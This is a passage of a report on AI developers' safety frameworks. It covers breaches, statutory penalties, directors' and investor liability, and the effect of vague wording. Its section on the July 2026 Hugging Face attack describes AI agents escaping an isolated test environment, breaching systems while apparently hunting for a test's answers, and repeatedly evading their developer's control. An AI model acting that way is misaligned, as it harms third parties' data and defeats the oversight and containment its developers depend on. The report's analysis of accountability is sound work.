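### Did named roles make a difference?

| Case | Responsible on paper | How it came to light | Who answered | What changed |
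|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Bing | Microsoft, which needed the joint board's clearance | Staff, then journalists, over several years | Microsoft spokespeople, one of whom denied it | No known change to the review process |
| Anthropic's evaluations | The RSO | Anthropic disclosed it | The company, as "we" | Three rules and one practice |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nobody named | Outsiders noticed that the report was missing | The head of product for Gemini | Google published a report |
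| xAI's deadline and Grok 4 | Nobody named | Outsiders noticed the date and the missing report | An outside safety adviser, on Grok 4 | xAI published both documents |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | The chief executive or a designee | A watchdog compared the system card with the framework | An unnamed spokesperson | A clarification in the system card |

Naming a responsible person or body did not reliably bring a breach to light sooner. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer and disclosed its lapses within about a year of adopting the policy. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint board with a clear role, yet the public waited years for a clear answer. The difference is probably due to what each could do after being ignored. Anthropic could review its own compliance and publish the result. The joint board could refuse clearance, but if a company went ahead without asking, it had no known duty to tell the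 directors or anyone else.

Outsiders learned of alleged breaches fastest when the evidence was public from the start. Anyone could see that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no report or that xAI's deadline had passed, and the Midas Project needed only two documents to make its case against OpenAI. The missing review in India left no public evidence. If a company published the date of each required approval, outsiders could see when one was missing.

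Nobody who approved a release in the five cases publicly explained the decision. Altman took personal responsibility for the exit agreements, but those were contracts rather than a release, and he said he had not known about the provision. Otherwise, companies answered through spokespeople, sometimes in great detail. After reports in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into a week, an unnamed representative described a plan, agreed with the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, to launch an earlier version if the tests found anything alarming (Sun Journal reprinted the account). The plan was good, but the account would have been more convincing from a named person.

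Assigning roles seems to help more with correcting lapses. Anthropic, which had given one person the job of implementing its policy, also reviewed the policy line by line and changed something for each lapse, though it mostly changed the rules. Google and xAI published their missing documents. Critics could demand no more than that, because nobody had promised to hold the model back until the report was ready.

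The precision of the commitment mattered at least as much as the roles. Being three days late was a breach because the policy set an interval, and xAI's missed deadline was a breach because the company had given itself three months. Nobody outside OpenAI can establish whether GPT-5.3-Codex broke the Preparedness Framework, because that depends on a disputed reading and on a quality that OpenAI cannot measure directly. Similarly, outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft's framework covers MAI-Thinking-1. It is unconfirmed whether anyone has accused Amazon of breaking its framework.

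Companies could easily remove some of this doubt. When staff first notice that a rule can be read two ways, whoever has authority to interpret it could publish a dated statement of the chosen reading before the next release it affects. At Anthropic that would be the RSO. OpenAI could give the job to the SAG, which already decides in unclear cases whether the framework covers a model. If OpenAI had published its reading of the autonomy condition in January 2026, the Midas Project could still have called the rule too weak, but it would have been much harder to allege a breach.

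Five cases are too few to show that any of these arrangements causes better behaviour, and the cases differ greatly in seriousness. Finishing a test three days late is much less serious than releasing a model to the public without a required review. It is also easier to admit, so Anthropic's candour in 2024 does not show how it would handle a serious breach. Its August 2026 admission about the missing biological filters is better evidence of that.

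Counting known breaches would be misleading too, because the companies that look hardest and publish most would look worst. The public knows about Anthropic's late evaluation only because Anthropic checked and reported it, and a company that never checked would have a clean record. A fairer count would include only the breaches that outsiders or leakers revealed before the company did. By that measure, Anthropic does well in these cases and Microsoft does badly. The measure would still favor companies that promise and publish little, because outsiders would have almost nothing to find.

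## Legal, financial and reputational consequences of a breach

A safety framework is a promise a company makes without receiving anything in return, so outsiders usually can't sue the company just for breaking it. No company is known to have paid a fine over any of the cases from Bing to GPT-5.3-Codex.

Other laws can make the promise enforceable. A statute may require the company to keep it, as California's SB 53 does. If the company repeats the promise to customers or investors and the promise isn't true, those customers or investors, or the state, may be able to sue for deception. A company can also make promises in an agreement with a government, as OpenAI did in its 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico article, describes that agreement as binding.

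### What the three AI statutes can cost a company

SB 53 provides the most direct route from a broken framework to a penalty. A developer with a frontier model and revenue above $500 million must follow the framework it publishes under the statute. It also must not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it is doing so, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that released the test-case model without a required approval would commit one violation, and it could commit a second if it then announced that it had followed its framework.

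New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will soon add similar duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of SB 53. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently fails to do so. The Act does not penalise breaking a framework as such. The Commission can also restrict a model or order the company to withdraw it, which would matter more to the safety team in the test case than a fine two years later.

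| Law | In force | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act, as amended | 1 January 2027 | New York's attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 8 or 23 minutes |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 11 days |

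The EU's maximum fine is the same whether or not a company signed the Code of Practice. Companies that signed the whole code, such as Anthropic, can rely on it to show compliance, and the Commission must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it can rely on that chapter but must show compliance on transparency and copyright another way. Meta and NVIDIA did not sign, so they need their own evidence for every duty that applies to them.

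All three statutes penalise the company, not the person who approved the release. Naming a role in the framework can still help the state prove its case. If a framework requires a particular officer's signature, investigators can ask to see it, and a missing signature is strong evidence of a breach. If the framework requires acceptance by an "appropriate governance function", as Google's does, investigators must first establish who that was, and Google could reply that it was whoever approved the release. The AI Office depends less on named roles, because signatories of the safety chapter must tell it how they decided to proceed with each model.

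### Eight minutes of revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, an average of $1 million every 7.8 minutes.

Four quarters at that rate would bring in $68 billion, and 3% of that is $2.04 billion, about 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation. However, the Commission calculates the limit from the previous financial year, so the limit on a fine imposed in 2026 would depend on Anthropic's much smaller revenue in 2025.

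A more useful comparison is between the fine and the cost of obeying the rule. Anthropic earns about $5.2 billion in four weeks at its third-quarter rate. If the four-week delay in the test case cost it only 1% of that, it would lose $52 million, or 52 times California's maximum fine. A company that considered no other consequence would release the model and pay the fine.

### Why Delaware directors can't just budget for the fine

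Anthropic, OpenAI's commercial company and Google's parent, Alphabet, are all Delaware corporations. Under Delaware law, a director who knowingly lets the company break the law for profit violates the duty of loyalty, even if the company gains overall. The state's Court of Chancery applied this principle in 2011 to Massey Energy, a coal company with a long record of safety violations, after an explosion killed 29 miners.

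SB 53 therefore matters more than its penalty suggests. Once a framework is binding in California, a director who votes to skip a required approval because the fine is small has knowingly chosen to break the law. If the framework were purely voluntary, the same vote might only be bad judgement, which Delaware courts rarely punish.

Directors also have a duty of oversight, which Delaware's Court of Chancery set out in the *Caremark* case in 1996. They can be personally liable if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system for learning about serious risks, or consciously ignored its warnings. In 2019 the state's supreme court let such a claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. The shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no committee or regular process for hearing about food safety, the central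 risk for a company that made only ice cream. Catastrophic misuse is probably as central a risk for Anthropic and OpenAI, but that is harder to argue for Amazon, which has many other businesses.

In 2023 the Court of Chancery held, in a case about McDonald's, that officers have the same duty within their own areas. A named role creates the most personal exposure under this duty. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could hardly claim that reports of skipped approvals were somebody else's concern, but an executive at a company with no assigned roles might.

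The standard is hard to meet because shareholders must show bad faith. An officer who read the evidence carefully, approved the model and turned out to be wrong would not be liable. Shareholders usually sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company rather than to people the model harmed. These suits take years, so the threat of one might influence a vote on day six, but no court would rule by day seven. Microsoft and SpaceX are incorporated in other states, whose courts need not follow Delaware's.

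### Promises to investors

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 also exposed it to lawsuits from investors. If its registration statement contained a material falsehood, such as saying that the Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases when nobody had asked the officer, investors who lost money could sue the company even if the mistake was honest. They could also sue the directors and the executives who signed the statement, who would have to prove that they had investigated with reasonable care to avoid liability. For later statements, investors would normally have to prove intent or recklessness. A specific statement about a commitment helps investors in either case because they can check whether it was true.

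Anthropic has protected itself partly by warning investors at length. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that the company's filing has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." In an amendment of 10 November, Anthropic added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident.

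Such warnings give little protection once the event they describe has happened. In 2018, Alphabet told investors that security flaws might harm its business when it had already discovered one in its social network, Google+. A federal appeals court let the investors' fraud claims proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to settle for $350 million. An AI company that told investors it "may" fail to follow its framework would have a similar problem if it had already failed to do so.

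Securities law can work against safety. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. Eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. An investor could complain that Anthropic had not disclosed the chance of such a pause clearly enough. Anthropic could answer that it had described its public mission and its power to delay models. As a public benefit corporation, it also has more room than an ordinary company to make that choice.

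### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days. OpenAI had been testing the models' cybersecurity abilities in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet.

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a test. The agents accessed five customer datasets but, according to Hugging Face, no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data or the availability of its services, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

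OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month. Bonta served his own on 30 September and sued 47 days later.

### What California alleges, and against whom

California Attorney General Bonta filed the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in San Francisco on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while it removed protections from experimental models and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. He writes that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable"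 and blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

The complaint's title page cites two older laws but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other law lets the state stop a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which could include the Preparedness Framework. A breach of SB 53 could count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but it is unconfirmed whether Bonta makes that argument or relies on either of OpenAI's frameworks.

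He had good reasons to choose the older laws. SB 53 provides for a penalty, while the Unfair Competition Law lets a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests models. SB 53's duty to report incidents also fits these events poorly. Loss of control over a model generally counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

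California sued the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1-100", placeholders that let the state add defendants later. It named no individuals and left out OpenAI OpCo LLC, the company that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework makes responsible for complying with SB 53. So OpenAI's choice of a responsible entity did not determine whom the state sued. The roles in Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework may also have been little help in identifying defendants, because they cover decisions on the framework's reports and safeguards, while the dispute concerns who allowed a test to run in a flawed environment.

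OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, its stronger safeguards and its new system for identifying when agents depart from instructions. He added that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office.

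The point about other laboratories may help OpenAI more with the public than in court. If the whole industry knew that agents could behave this way, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. The published reports are a better answer to the claim that OpenAI hides its failures, but Bonta disputes how complete they are. He alleges that OpenAI disclosed 27 incidents publicly but admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The difference does not prove deception, since the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but OpenAI would need to explain how it chose which ones to publish.

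Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him describing the company's response to his subpoenas as public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications. A decision record for the July tests, with a name, a date and the reasons for running them, would have answered some of his questions and could have given him an individual to sue.

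The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, as well as restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. The total depends on what the judge counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counts once against both defendants, the penalties come to $400,000. If each of the 700 agents counts, they come to $3.5 million. Courts may instead count each misleading statement that reached the public. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties calculated that way against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh. A general assurance to millions of users could therefore cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

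### When a state sues the chief executive

Deception law can reach individuals. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued Sam Altman and five OpenAI entities over ChatGPT's safety. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation. The Alabama Attorney General's Office also named Altman in the title of its announcement about Hugging Face, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), but it addressed the subpoena's demands to the company.

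In general, executives are personally liable for a company's deception only if they took part in it, or knew about it and had the power to stop it. A framework that makes the chief executive the decision-maker, as OpenAI's does, helps a state prove that the chief executive had that power. The state would still want evidence that the chief executive knew about the deception, such as a record of what they read.

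*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. The suits allege that ChatGPT harms children and misleads adults, so they don't depend on who approves a frontier model.

On 12 November, four advocacy groups filed a broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The groups quote the companies' own warnings about catastrophe and name no individuals. Private groups have a harder task than Bonta because they must show that they themselves lost money or property through the alleged conduct.

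### Has a damaged reputation changed what companies do?

The clearest example is OpenAI's exit agreements. Within days of the agreements becoming public in May 2024, the company stopped asking departing staff to promise not to criticise it and released most former employees from that promise. There had been no new law or court order, so publicity is by far the most likely cause.

Departures are harder to interpret. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable future systems, resigned that same month and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI may have been responding to Leike, but it was also about to train a new flagship model and presented the committee partly in connection with that. Staff pressure does not always favour caution. In 2023, OpenAI's employees threatened to leave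 to bring Altman back.

Ratings have produced less visible change. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the best grade in its safety index, a C+, and gave xAI and Meta a D. xAI, which had already missed its own deadline, finished its framework a month later. Meta named its decision-makers in April 2026, when it was already subject to SB 53. For both companies, the bad grade was only one of several reasons to act.

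No large customer is confirmed to have left a developer for breaking its safety framework. Business customers could put real pressure on a developer through contracts that require it to follow its framework and report breaches. As for investors, the advocacy groups' lawsuit against Anthropic did not stop the company from listing its shares a week later.

After the July attack, OpenAI built more isolated testing environments, restricted internet access and added monitoring. It also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), requesting that the law "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

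OpenAI made its request to California almost three months before Bonta sued, so the lawsuit can't have caused it, though the 15 states' letter and the bad publicity might have. But OpenAI had just lost control of hundreds of agents and would probably have secured its testing environment without outside pressure. The request is weaker evidence of changed conduct, because a company gives up little by supporting a stricter law until the law passes, and the law would bind its competitors too.

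### Does liability reward vague text?

Suppose two companies release the test-case model on day seven over the safety team's objection. One had promised that its head of safety must approve every release, and the other had promised an "appropriate" review. The first company has plainly broken SB 53, while the second may have done nothing unlawful. A lawyer advising either company could reasonably suggest the second company's wording next time.

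Securities law creates a similar incentive. In a 2021 case about Goldman Sachs, the US Supreme Court held that a more generic false statement may be less likely to have affected the share price. Investors therefore have a harder time suing over a promise to "take safety seriously" than over a promise that a named officer will sign.

Google's framework seems to fit this argument, because the timing of its changes is consistent with a legal motive. The company removed its three councils in version 3.0, published on 22 September 2025, nine days after California's legislature passed SB 53 and a week before the governor signed it. Rewriting a framework takes longer than nine days, but Google had been able to follow the bill for months, and the EU Code had come out in July.

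Yet removing the names barely reduced Google's liability, because version 2.0 already let it use other bodies. Google may have removed them because it was reorganising the councils, or because it wanted one document to cover the whole company instead of only DeepMind. It may also have moved the details into a confidential document for the EU. The dates fit these explanations equally well.

Anthropic and OpenAI instead kept their detailed voluntary frameworks and wrote separate documents to comply with the law. This limits liability without making the voluntary ones vague. Anthropic has even added detail to its voluntary policy since SB 53 took effect, including the trustees' power to demand an outside review. But the most informative promises may be the hardest to enforce. Both companies also had an ordinary reason to write a second document, since California's definition of catastrophic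 risk covers much smaller disasters than their own frameworks do.

xAI's record is mixed. It gave risk owners more duties when it rewrote its framework for SB 53, the opposite of what the argument predicts, but six months later it dropped some of those duties and its numerical threshold for biology. Meta named two decision-makers three months after SB 53 took effect, so the law clearly doesn't prevent a company from being specific.

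Vagueness also carries legal risks. SB 53 requires a framework to describe the company's governance practices, and one that barely does so might not comply. California's case against OpenAI rests partly on fairly general assurances about monitoring and secure testing. If Bonta wins on those, companies will have less reason to think general language protects them, and a company with a precise procedure will at least be able to show that it followed that procedure.

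Companies have an incentive to limit their liability by not identifying who approves a release, but the published record can't show how much this has influenced any of these texts. Drafts and internal emails might, and a lawsuit could force a company to hand some of them over. The company could usually withhold its lawyers' advice, though, which is where a recommendation to remove a name would most likely appear. Legislators could amend SB 53 without that evidence. If it required every framework to give the job title of the person who approves a release, a company could no longer reduce its liability by omitting it.
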